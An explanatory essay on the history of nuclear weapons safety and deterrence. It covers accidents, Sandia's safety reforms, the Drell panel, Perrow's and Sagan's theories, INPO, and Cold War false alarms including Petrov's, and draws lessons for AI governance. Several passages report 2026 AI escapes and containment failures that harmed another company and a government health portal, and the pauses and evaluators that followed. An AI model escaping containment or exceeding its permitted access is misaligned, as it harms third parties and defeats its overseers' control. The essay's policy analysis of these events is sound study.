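These were real costs, but the people who weighed them against safety did not bear both sides equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety device removes a one-in-100,000 chance of an accidental explosion over a bomb's life and adds a one-in-1,000 chance that the bomb fails in war. Suppose also that an accidental explosion would be 1,000 times as bad for the country as one dud. If a dud counts as 1, the device avoids an expected harm of

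$$10^{-5} \times 1000 = 0.01$$

and adds an expected harm of $10^{-3} \times 1 = 0.001$, so the country should want it. A commander who would bear the whole cost of the dud but only a twentieth of the cost of the accident compares 0.0005 with 0.001 and turns the device down. He can do so without being careless or bad at arithmetic.

The armed forces had something to lose from an accident. Sandia's 1959 safety study, in the National Security Archive's collection, warned that the public reaction could lead to a "disastrous curtailment of military readiness". But commanders thought an explosion too unlikely for this to matter much. In the same month General Thomas Power, who led the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber and missile force, called the possibility "extremely remote" and asked for a balance between safety and quick reaction. One safety control he wanted to replace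 was the cord for pulling out a bomb's safing pins, which he found inconvenient. Two years later, at Goldsboro, the aircraft pulled that cord as it broke up, so replacing it might have made the bombs safer.

Secrecy further weakened the pressure to make weapons safer. The physicist who wrote the 1959 study had to collect accident data from reluctant armed services, and he recommended a regular channel for reporting every accident to the Atomic Energy Commission. Bob Peurifoy, who later led the campaign for safer weapons at Sandia, said he had not known about many of the accidents because he had no access to the reports. The public usually learned about an accident only if it was too big to hide.

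The laboratories were also in a weak position to insist on safer designs. The military set the requirements for each weapon and could veto a design, while the Atomic Energy Commission paid for it. Peurifoy called the military "a customer who had no budget responsibility". Laboratories that competed for this customer's work were reluctant to criticise it. A Sandia executive who demonstrated an early permissive action link remembered the military telling him that he had found an interesting solution to a problem they did not have. The President and the Bomb, a website that describes Sandia's documentary about always/never, also notes that the military resisted strong links and weak links.

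### From Goldsboro to the retrofits

The Air Force continued to fly armed bombers on airborne alert for seven years after Goldsboro. McNamara wanted to stop the flights after Palomares, but the Joint Chiefs objected and they settled on fewer flights. The Thule crash ended them in 1968. By then missiles in silos and submarines could survive a surprise attack, so the military lost much less by giving up the flights than it would have in 1961.

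Peurifoy took charge of weapon development at Sandia in September 1973 and read the accident reports, which he said scared him badly. He required the new safety design in all new weapons and, with his vice president, Glenn Fowler, proposed to modify or retire the old ones. Sandia's other managers heard the proposal in February 1974. Stevens, the head of the safety department, recalled that their reactions ranged from indifference to direct opposition. Some managers objected that a retrofit would suggest Sandia had made mistakes. Others expected new weapons to replace the old ones anyway and preferred to spend the money on research. Sandia could not order the armed services to change anything, so Fowler and Peurifoy took their warning to the Atomic Energy Commission that spring.

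The first weapon with the new design, the B61-5 bomb, entered the stockpile in 1977, sixteen years after Goldsboro. The Pentagon accepted Sandia's recommendations for older weapons in principle in 1979, and the changes that followed improved the stockpile. But when a Sandia engineer reviewed the programme in the late 1980s, the four weapon types the laboratory had called urgent in the mid-1970s were still a concern. Around the same time, the Defense Department was keeping unmodified B28 bombs off alert and planning to retire them in the early 1990s.

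The expected replacements lengthened the delay. If a safer bomb is due in three years, modifying the old one looks wasteful. If the new bomb is then delayed by another three years, the same argument applies. Each decision can be reasonable, but the old bomb still spends more than a decade on alert.

### What the Drell panel found

The deadlock ended when the argument became public. In spring 1990 the weapons laboratories recommended keeping a short-range missile, the SRAM-A, off bombers on runway alert, and *The Washington Post* reported on the safety problems. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990), Energy Department officials told a Senate committee in May that all the weapons were now safe, but testimony from the directors of the three laboratories undercut that claim. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney soon took the missile off the alert bombers.

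The House of Representatives set up its own panel of three senior physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford. The panel's report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), praised the services' professionalism in handling weapons. No accident had scattered plutonium since airborne alert ended in 1968, even though the new safety designs had reached only part of the stockpile by 1990. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from flying fewer armed bombers, which needed no new technology.

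The panel was much harsher about how officials made decisions. Known serious problems had gone unattended for at least ten years. The stockpile improvement programme had prioritised building new weapons, and many old ones stayed in service because replacements were expected. Official policy was "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", so operational requirements took priority over safety.

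Most of the panel's recommendations about process gave safety advocates more power within the organisation:

- "Red Teams" would challenge every weapon's design and procedures, and could take unresolved disputes up to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy.
- An Energy Department official would chair the three-member Nuclear Weapons Council on safety questions, because the other two members came from Defense.
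- The laboratories would compete to design warheads "as safe as physically possible", and only afterwards would officials decide whether the cost in weight or yield was acceptable.

The last of these reversed the usual order, in which designers met the military requirements and then added what safety they could.

The Cold War was ending at the same time, so making weapons safer required less military sacrifice. President George H. W. Bush took the remaining bombers off alert in 1991. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a brief by a disarmament group, judged in the mid-1990s that the panel's concerns had mostly been dealt with, largely by retiring weapons. Those retirements make it hard to know how much the panel's reforms would have achieved if the military had still wanted every bomb. The Navy kept the W88, a new submarine warhead, as it was, although whether to redesign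 it had been one of the panel's hardest questions. The W88 sat close to a rocket motor that could detonate, and it lacked insensitive high explosive, a type that is very hard to set off by accident.

### Will complex systems always fail?

The weapons history described so far suggests that people with better incentives would have fixed the problem sooner. The sociologist Charles Perrow, however, thought that some systems would have serious accidents even if everybody running them was competent and wanted to be safe. He developed the idea while studying the accident of 28 March 1979 at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984).

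At Three Mile Island, pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left their valves closed after maintenance. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to release it but then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out to show that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators thought it meant that the valve had closed. Cooling water was pouring out, but because of a misleading gauge, the operators thought the reactor had too much water. They cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

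None of these faults was extraordinary. Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. It was complex, in that failures in separate parts could combine in ways nobody had foreseen and operators could not see. It was also tightly coupled, meaning that one step followed another quickly, with little slack to stop and think. He argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that no safeguard was designed for. No way of organising the staff can fully solve this, because complexity requires people on the spot to be free to improvise, while tight coupling requires them to follow strict central procedures. By "normal" he meant that such accidents are inherent in the system, even if they are rare.

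Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to refute this. Aircraft carriers launch and land jets on a crowded deck with a young crew with high turnover, yet they have few serious accidents. The researchers found leaders who put safety first, people who checked each other's work, constant training and a habit of learning from small mistakes. They also found a partial answer to Perrow's dilemma. A carrier follows strict rank in routine work, but anyone on deck, however junior, can stop a landing that looks dangerous.

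### Sagan's test

The political scientist Scott Sagan checked these theories against declassified records of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). This was a hard test for Perrow's theory because good organisation seemed most likely to prevent accidents in the military, which had enormous resources, strict discipline and no accidental nuclear war on its record.

Sagan found many close calls, several of them during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. On the night of 25 October, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, fired at it and raised the sabotage alarm. This set off alarms at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired incorrectly and gave nuclear-armed fighters the signal to take off. The pilots had been told that there would be no drills, so they believed that war had begun. An officer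 stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida. Their radar had just been turned towards Cuba as an extra safeguard. Somebody had been running a test tape of a simulated attack when a real satellite came over the horizon, and the operators confused the two. The officers waited for the predicted impact near Tampa, but nothing happened.

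In both cases, something meant to make the country safer nearly caused a disaster. Sagan saw the same pattern at Thule, where the bomber sent to prevent a false alarm could have caused one by crashing.

Some of this is simple arithmetic. Suppose a task fails if all $n$ backup devices fail, each with probability $q$, and each device also has a small probability $c$ of causing an accident by itself. The total risk is approximately

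$$q^n + nc$$

If $q$ is one in 100 and $c$ is one in 100,000, the risk with one, two, three and four devices is as follows.

| Devices | All fail together | One causes an accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 100,000 | about 12 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 100,000 | about 3.1 in 100,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 4 in 100,000 | about 4 in 100,000 |

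The third device improves safety but the fourth reduces it, even though the devices are assumed to fail independently. People's reactions can make this worse. A guard may pay less attention if he knows that somebody else is watching, and a commander may use a new safety device as a reason to fly more armed aircraft. The Air Force became more receptive to the Crescent bomb partly because it might have allowed airborne alert to resume.

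Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the nuclear record better than the Berkeley researchers' theory did, and he added organisational politics to it. Units that had a close call often wrote the report on it themselves, and they had careers and budgets to protect. This limits how much organisations learn from close calls, and the Berkeley researchers' theory depends on that learning.

La Porte replied that his group had described how some organisations perform well and had never promised that every organisation could. The number of close calls can't settle the disagreement, because an incident like the officer on the runway at Volk Field can be cited as evidence that the system worked or that it nearly failed. How organisations respond to incidents is better evidence, and the sixteen years of argument between Peurifoy's first proposal and the SRAM-A's removal from alert are a poor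 record of learning.

Still, the same record counts against the most pessimistic reading of Perrow. Sandia made bombs safer by making their safety depend on fewer parts, and the Air Force made accidents rarer by grounding armed bombers. These organisations had some choice over how complex their weapons were and how often they exposed them to accidents, and they could reduce both once someone gave them an incentive.

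### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Companies in civil nuclear power changed much faster. In 1977, eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there noticed within about twenty minutes, but the lesson never reached the crew at Three Mile Island. Within a year of the accident, the electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly to make sure that plants shared such lessons.

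The companies had good reason to care about each other's plants. David Victor, a policy scholar who sits on INPO's advisory board, explains in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) that bad performance by one company could destroy public confidence in all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. Federal law also requires every reactor operator in the country to contribute, today more than $150 million per reactor, if an accident's cost exceeds the damaged plant's own insurance.

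INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years, including experienced staff from other companies who can recognise a badly run control room. The team watches people work for about two weeks, then reports privately to the company's chief executive and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. At an annual meeting, INPO showed the chief executives how the plants had done, so an executive with a poor rating had to face colleagues whose businesses he was putting at risk. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

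The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed all this with its power to close a plant. That power mattered at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which INPO had criticised for years while its owner did little. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure removed the company's top executives only after that order, when INPO's president wrote a damning letter to the owner's board.

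In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the early 1990s it had about one. In 1980 the plants generated 56 percent of the electricity they could have, and by 2002 they generated about 90 percent. Not all of this improvement was due to INPO, since the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and some of the worst plants closed.

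These figures also measure routine reliability better than the risk of a disaster. No American power reactor core has melted since 1979, in more than 4,000 reactor-years. If the true risk were one in 1,000 per reactor-year, the chance of such a record would be $e^{-4}$, or about 2 percent. At one in 10,000, the level regulators aim for, it would be about 67 percent. So the record is strong evidence against the higher risk, but it doesn't show that the industry has met the target. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found damage that neither INPO nor the regulator had caught. Acid had eaten through the reactor's lid until only a steel lining about a centimetre thick held back the pressure.

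Outsiders find it hard to judge INPO's work because its plant reports are confidential. A campaign group sued to get copies from the regulator and lost in 1992. The secrecy probably makes plant staff more candid, but the public has to trust an industry body's private opinion of its own members.

### Are AI companies hostages of one another?

Akhil Bhardwaj applied the hostage argument to AI in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026). He says the large AI firms increasingly understand that they depend on each other's behaviour. He offers the nuclear industry as a blueprint for how they could regulate themselves, but he also considers government regulation essential.

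Bhardwaj argues that AI companies depend on each other in two ways, which have opposite effects on safety. If one company has a terrible accident, the public may turn against all of them, which gives each a reason to police the rest. But if one pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow, which gives each a reason to cut corners. Nuclear utilities mostly faced the first problem. They were regional monopolies with captive customers, so they lost nothing by teaching each other how to run their plants. AI companies compete for the same customers and staff, and an inspector from a rival would see valuable trade secrets.

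| What made INPO work | Electricity companies after 1979 | AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One firm's accident hurts the others | Strongly, through public opinion, regulation and shared payments | Partly, through public opinion and possible regulation |
| Firms can show each other their operations | Mostly, because they rarely compete | With difficulty, because they compete directly |
| Inspectors know what to look for | Yes, for plants of familiar design | Only partly, because each new model may fail differently |
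| A regulator can shut a firm's operation | Yes | No federal regulator has a comparable power over frontier models |

Victor considers the weakness in the last row the most serious. In the KPBS radio interview *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, he says that almost every successful case of self-regulation had a government ready to do something worse, and that Washington currently signals that it does not want to regulate AI. He also points out that INPO deals with the risk of operating a known technology, and he thinks genetic engineering may be a better guide to the risk of inventing a dangerous one. Most of the AI escapes of 2026 happened during training or testing, so they are closer to invention. To avoid having rivals inspect each other, Victor suggests hiring independent engineers on good salaries.

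The always/never conflict carries over to AI better than INPO does. A developer loses customers immediately if its model refuses reasonable requests or stops too often. If the model helps to cause a rare catastrophe, most of the victims will be strangers. The pressure to make a model useful is in one respect stronger than the pressure on the Strategic Air Command to make its bombs reliable, because customers test a model every day, whereas nobody ever used the bombs in war and discovered a dud. Customers can also put pressure on a developer directly. Gibbons describes how the Defense Department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to give way over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Courts have called that step unlawful.

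Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons*, a repost of a September 2026 article from The Conversation, correctly notes that nuclear accidents happened even though states controlled the technology. But it goes too far in inferring that neither regulation nor international cooperation would do much for AI safety. Although government ownership did not make the Strategic Air Command careful, and a treaty would not have changed the arming switches, other acts of government did change what organisations did. Examples are Walske's numerical limits, the 1990 congressional hearings and the order closing Peach Bottom.

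### Pauses, evaluators and the White House Accord

In 2026 the AI companies reacted quickly to their own failures. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and stopped its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another containment failure in September, OpenAI paused most work in which its most capable models used tools, then shelved the release of its newest model.

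Like the end of airborne alert, these pauses reduce the opportunities for accidents but do not fix the underlying weakness. They came within weeks, while the Air Force took seven years, and they cost the companies money. Publicity explains some of the difference. The Air Force could keep most of its accidents secret, whereas OpenAI's victims included another company and an Australian government health portal, whose incident became public on 23 September. Victor also mentions growing exposure to lawsuits. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to restart, and nobody outside could challenge those decisions.

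Embedded evaluators are supposed to fill that gap. On 12 September Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Victor thinks the idea resembles INPO but lacks the independence it needs. The Drell panel's Red Teams suggest that independence would require an evaluator who finds a serious fault to have someone to report it to who doesn't profit from the model's release and has the power to stop it. Victor is alarmed by reports that some AI companies ignored their own staff's warnings. Peurifoy's experience suggests that an evaluator who can only warn may wait a long time for anyone to act.

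On 29 September, the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised internal controls, a dedicated internal oversight function, independent outside audits and board supervision. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, objects that it has no effective means of enforcement. The content is better than this criticism implies, because the promises are close to what INPO asks of its members. But the accord has nothing like the ratings, insurance premiums or closure order that gave INPO's members a reason to avoid a bad inspection. No audit under it has been reported. OpenAI's call in December for industry-wide capability limits suggests that at least one signatory doesn't think the accord is enough.

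Some critics do not trust the companies to organise their own restraint. *‘Hit the Brakes’* (Conley, 2026) reports that progressive lawmakers took Amodei's warning as a reason for Congress and regulators to lead instead. Matt Stoller, in an essay circulated by nuclear-news as *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026), argues that ordinary negligence and fraud law could manage even very serious AI risks if courts applied it to the people in charge. Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, suspects that the companies want an exemption from competition law so that they can stop competing with each other. His objection is much stronger against an agreement to slow down together, which would directly limit competition, than against peer inspection, which INPO carried out without telling its members how much electricity to sell.

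More safeguards alone won't fix the incentives either. In *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, Chen (2026) quotes a former OpenAI safety lead who wants "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning before releases. Sagan's work is a reason to put more weight on the planning than on the redundancy. Hatz cites a model of technology races in which spending on safety can increase total risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

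Insurance might give AI companies a reason to care about inspections before a disaster, because an insurer could raise premiums after a bad inspection, as the nuclear industry's mutual insurer does. But an insurer needs to estimate how likely a catastrophe is and how much it could cost, and nobody can yet estimate either for a frontier model. Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not fully cover a large reactor accident. Congress capped the reactor companies' liability, which got the reactors built but left the public with the rest of the risk.

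## How nuclear deterrence works, and what it depends on

Strong links and grounded bombers protected the United States from accidents with its own weapons, but they could not stop an enemy from attacking. To prevent an attack, Cold War governments relied mainly on the threat of retaliation. They kept weapons ready for use at short notice to make the threat believable, and this readiness had caused many of the accidents.

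### When a threat is enough

Suppose a government is considering a nuclear attack. If it holds back, nothing changes and its payoff is 0. If it attacks, it gains $G$, perhaps by disarming a rival. But with probability $r$ the victim retaliates, and the attacker loses $L$. On average the attack is worth $G - rL$, so the threat deters it when

$$rL > G$$

If $G = 10$ and $L = 90$, $r$ must exceed $10/90$, or about 11 percent. A threat can therefore work even if the victim would probably fail to carry it out, as long as the loss would be large compared with the gain.

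Deterrence depends on the attacker's own estimate of $r$. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) notes that a presumed ability to strike back is not enough, because the enemy also has to understand the threat. The Soviet Union later ignored this with Perimeter, a system from the 1980s. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Perimeter let a few officers in a deep bunker send launch orders if they had lost contact with their leaders and nuclear weapons were exploding. This made retaliation more likely, but Moscow kept the system secret, so it could hardly have raised Washington's estimate of $r$.

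### Striking second

In the 1950s many commentators assumed that any nuclear arsenal would deter an attack. The journalist Richard Rovere thought it would be insane for the Soviet Union to attack even if it had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and America had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, disagreed. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) calculated that each bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving, even if the ten were in separate, heavily protected shelters. The chance that at least one survived would be about one in 100,000. If the attacker's gain is $G = 10$, the harm from retaliation would have to exceed a million on the same scale to deter it.

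What a country needs, Wohlstetter argued, is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Matching the enemy's weapons one for one does not provide it, since a single old bomb can destroy a great many new aircraft on the ground. He listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. Suppose a force has a 65 percent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles. Its chance of clearing all five is

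$$0.65^5 \approx 0.116$$

which is barely above the 11 percent in the example. If the chance at just one hurdle falls to 60 percent, the total drops to 10.7 percent and the threat no longer deters.

Spreading bombers over more bases helped only up to a point, because a new base cost much more than the extra weapon an enemy needed to destroy it. Missile submarines, which the United States first sent on patrol in 1960, were better able to survive an attack, because an enemy would have to find nearly all of them at about the same time. But they did less well at another of Wohlstetter's hurdles, receiving the order to retaliate, because it is difficult to communicate with a submerged submarine.

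When two rivals both have a second-strike capability, each can destroy the other even after being attacked first. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction, or MAD. American officials did not want this at first. In the early 1960s, the Air Force officer Glenn Kent spent most of a year studying how to limit the damage from a Soviet attack with missile defences, shelters and strikes on Soviet weapons. According to his memoir, *Thinking About America’s Defense*, he found that the Soviets could overwhelm any such measures with a bigger attack that cost less than the measures did. The Pentagon then prioritised a secure second strike over limiting damage. By the late 1960s, its planners believed that being able to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry was enough to deter an attack.

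Neither side simply accepted mutual vulnerability. In a doctoral dissertation, Milne (2017) asks whether nuclear rivals regard it as inescapable, and the American record gives some reason to doubt that they do. The United States kept building missiles accurate enough to hit Soviet silos, and its navy tracked Soviet submarines throughout the Cold War.

### What the condition takes for granted

The inequality is simple because it leaves out the conditions that must hold before anyone can assign values to $r$ and $L$. Nuclear weapons met most of these conditions unusually well.

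| Requirement | Why deterrence needs it | How far nuclear weapons met it |
|---|---|---|
| A visible act | Nobody retaliates for an attack they have not noticed | Satellites and radars detect missiles in flight, and nobody can overlook a nuclear explosion |
| A known attacker | An attacker who expects to stay anonymous expects no punishment | Very few states could mount a large attack, and a missile's track points back to its launch site |
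| A surviving arsenal | Without one, $r$ is close to zero | Submarines met this best, and bombers on the ground worst |
| A credible threat | The attacker must believe that the victim would choose to retaliate | Easy to believe after an attack on the victim's own cities, harder after an attack on an ally |
| A loss nobody doubts | An attacker who disputes $L$ may gamble | Hiroshima and hundreds of later tests settled the matter |
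| Few decision-makers | Each additional one may miscalculate, or value $G$ and $L$ differently | Two governments dominated the Cold War, but today's nine nuclear states form 36 pairs |

Credibility caused the most trouble for deterrence. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, with nuclear weapons if necessary, but once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, keeping that promise might have meant losing some of them. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, credits Henry Kissinger with recognizing in 1957 that opponents had little reason to believe a threat to start an all-out nuclear war, because carrying it out risked general destruction. The United States responded by preparing smaller nuclear options and keeping troops in Europe, where any invasion would kill Americans.

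Those troops acted as a tripwire. *Credible Commitments* explains that a deterrent threat can be passive, because a government can set up the tripwire and then wait indefinitely to see whether its opponent acts. Forcing an opponent to stop or reverse something it is already doing is harder, because the government has to set a deadline and then act if the opponent misses it.

### Crises as games of chicken

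The condition applies to a government calmly weighing whether to attack. In most Cold War crises, neither side wanted war, but each wanted the other to back down, like the two drivers in the game of chicken. One side's payoffs might be as follows.

| | The rival yields | The rival stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 0 | −10 |
| **Stand firm** | 10 | −90 |

In equilibrium either side may be the one that yields, and nothing in the game determines which. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random, with odds that leave the other nothing to gain from changing its own. If the rival stands firm with probability $p$, yielding is worth $-10p$ on average, and standing firm is worth $10(1-p) - 90p$. These are equal when

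$$-10p = 10 - 100p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{1}{9}$$

Each side therefore stands firm one time in nine. Both do so, and disaster follows, in $1/81$ of crises, or about 1.2 percent. Over twenty independent crises the chance of at least one disaster is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{80}{81}\right)^{20} \approx 0.22$$

or 22 percent. Leaders do not roll dice, of course. The randomness stands for each side's uncertainty about how determined the other is.

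These figures are only illustrative. Nobody has measured the payoffs of the Berlin or Cuban crises, and real crises are not independent, because leaders who have frightened themselves once may behave differently the next time. Surprisingly, more destructive weapons make crises safer in the model, provided that leaders stay in control of what happens. If the loss from disaster is 180 instead of 90, each side stands firm only one time in 18, and disasters become a quarter as likely.

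Thomas Schelling, an economist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on game theory, based his theory of brinkmanship on the fact that leaders do not fully control a nuclear crisis. No sane leader can convincingly threaten to choose a much larger loss to avoid a smaller one. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his image of two climbers arguing while roped together at the edge of a crevasse. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can edge closer to the drop, where one of them might slip and pull the other down. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) calls raising the risk in this way "the threat that leaves something to chance".

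The numbers from the game can illustrate such a contest. If holding out carries a risk of war $k$, and the leader otherwise neither gains nor loses, a leader who holds out loses $90k$ on average. A leader who would lose 10 by yielding should therefore yield once $k$ passes 11 percent, while one who would lose 20 should hold out until 22 percent. The second leader can raise the risk to 15 percent and expect the first to yield, but both face that risk of war until the first does.

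Brinkmanship works only if the risk is real. A government with perfect control over its forces could only threaten deliberate suicide. Schelling's argument is therefore in tension with the always/never rule, because the engineers were trying to eliminate the accidents that can make brinkmanship frightening.

### The price of being ready

Protecting second-strike capability made accidents more likely in peacetime. Wohlstetter warned in 1958 that keeping more armed bombers in the air would increase this risk. At the time, American bombers spent about four percent of their hours flying, often without bombs. The Air Force then expanded airborne alert so that some bombers would survive a surprise attack. Bombers on these flights later crashed at Palomares and Thule.

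Missiles in silos created a different problem, because a president might launch them on a false warning and could not then recall them. The Air Force designed the Minuteman, its main long-range missile from the 1960s, to launch within minutes. The National Security Archive (2019) notes that this speed suited a pre-emptive strike, which American war plans included from 1960 as an option if Washington learned that an attack was coming. The speed also allowed launch on warning, which means firing the missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them.

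Fear of being second can also weaken deterrence directly. So far, a government that held back has been safe. Now suppose that it expects its rival to attack with probability $q$, which would cost it $D$, and that striking first would prevent this but might still bring retaliation. Holding back is now worth $-qD$, and deterrence requires

$$rL > G + qD$$

If $G = 10$, $L = 90$, $D = 100$ and the victim has an even chance of retaliating, attacking becomes the better choice once $q$ passes 35 percent. If the victim is 95 percent likely to retaliate, that threshold rises to about 76 percent. A country with a secure arsenal therefore gives its rival less reason to strike first out of fear. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether such fears could multiply even when both sides are rational, with each growing more afraid because it knows the other is afraid.

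A false warning is even worse, because a leader who believes that enemy missiles are already in flight expects to suffer the loss whatever he does. The threat of retaliation therefore no longer deters him.

### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board.

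Software for simulating an attack had been running on NORAD's computers for a test, and the simulation had somehow got into the live display. That is the official explanation in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a set of memos by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown that includes Brown's report, as defense secretary, to President Carter. Within a minute, officers saw signs that did not fit a real attack. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars that would have tracked them detected none and the warning satellites detected no launches, though both systems were working normally. In less than six minutes, an emergency conference judged the alarm false. The alarm never reached the next level of conference, which would have included the president.

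Accounts disagree about how far the alert went. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter in a secret memo that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level and no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated. Brown had a reason to play the episode down, but Carter could check his account. Later writers may also have confused this alarm with the ones that followed.

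NORAD's warning system produced false alarms on 3 and 6 June 1980. Its computers continually sent out messages reporting "000" missiles, and a fault turned some of the zeros into twos. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines, then stood down when satellites and radars showed no missiles. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, although Defense Secretary Harold Brown admitted that NORAD could not get the chip to fail again in tests.

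In the best-known story from these months, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told in a 3 a.m. call that 2,200 missiles were on their way, and he was about to wake the president when another call cancelled the alarm. Former CIA director Robert Gates dated the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits much better, because PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the November warning shortly before 9 a.m.

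The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev read about the November alarm and wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Soviets found the American reply unsatisfactory. Brown assured Carter that although false alerts would happen again, the people reading the data would prevent anything irreversible. He also wrote that "the systems worked as designed", much as Sandia's engineers had said of the bomb at Goldsboro.

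Scott Sagan, whose work on nuclear close calls led him to expect accidents in complex systems, was less reassured. Officers might have been more likely to believe the screens during a political crisis, or if a real Soviet missile test had taken place at the same moment. Suppose, for illustration, that the system always detects a real attack and also produces one convincing false alarm every 1,000 nights. On a quiet night, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, an alarm is about 1,000 times more likely to be false than real. In a crisis, when that chance seems to be one in 100, the same alarm is about ten times more likely to be real than false. Human judgment is therefore a weaker safeguard in a crisis, when a mistake would matter most.

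### Petrov's night

The next serious alarm came at a worse time. Early in September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into its airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The United States was also preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes a secret American review that concluded Soviet leaders believed Washington was seeking superiority so that it could possibly strike first. In the terms used above, their estimate of $q$ had risen.

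Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the warning satellites. The system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) quotes him as saying, "The siren howled, but I just sat there for a few seconds." He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, he also gave weight to the ground radars, which had detected nothing. He told his superiors that the alarm was false. Investigators later found that a satellite, Cosmos 1382, had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as missile launches.

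The World says that Petrov alone stopped the Soviets from retaliating. Pavel Podvig, who runs the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), praises Petrov's judgment but disputes this. He thinks the story wrongly assumes that the Soviet Union was prepared, as the United States was, to launch as soon as its satellites reported an attack. Petrov could neither order nor veto a launch. If Soviet leaders had believed a warning, they would first have issued a preliminary command that unlocked the system so it could transmit a launch order. They would have ordered a launch only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

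Chatham House makes the more modest claim that Petrov's report prevented a possible preliminary command. This seems about right. That command would still have been dangerous, because American intelligence might have noticed Soviet forces preparing to fire, in a month when each side already suspected the other.

### Deterrence or luck?

Deterrence works on people making a deliberate choice. In a speech that Kluth quotes, President Kennedy feared a nuclear war that began "by accident or miscalculation or by madness", and the threat of retaliation does much less to prevent such a war. So deterrence and luck can both help explain why there has been no nuclear war, and the argument is over how much each contributed.

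People who think nuclear deterrence works can point out that the great powers fought two world wars in the 31 years before Hiroshima and have fought none since. The only nuclear attacks in history, in August 1945, were against a country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. When war looked close during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American ones from Turkey.

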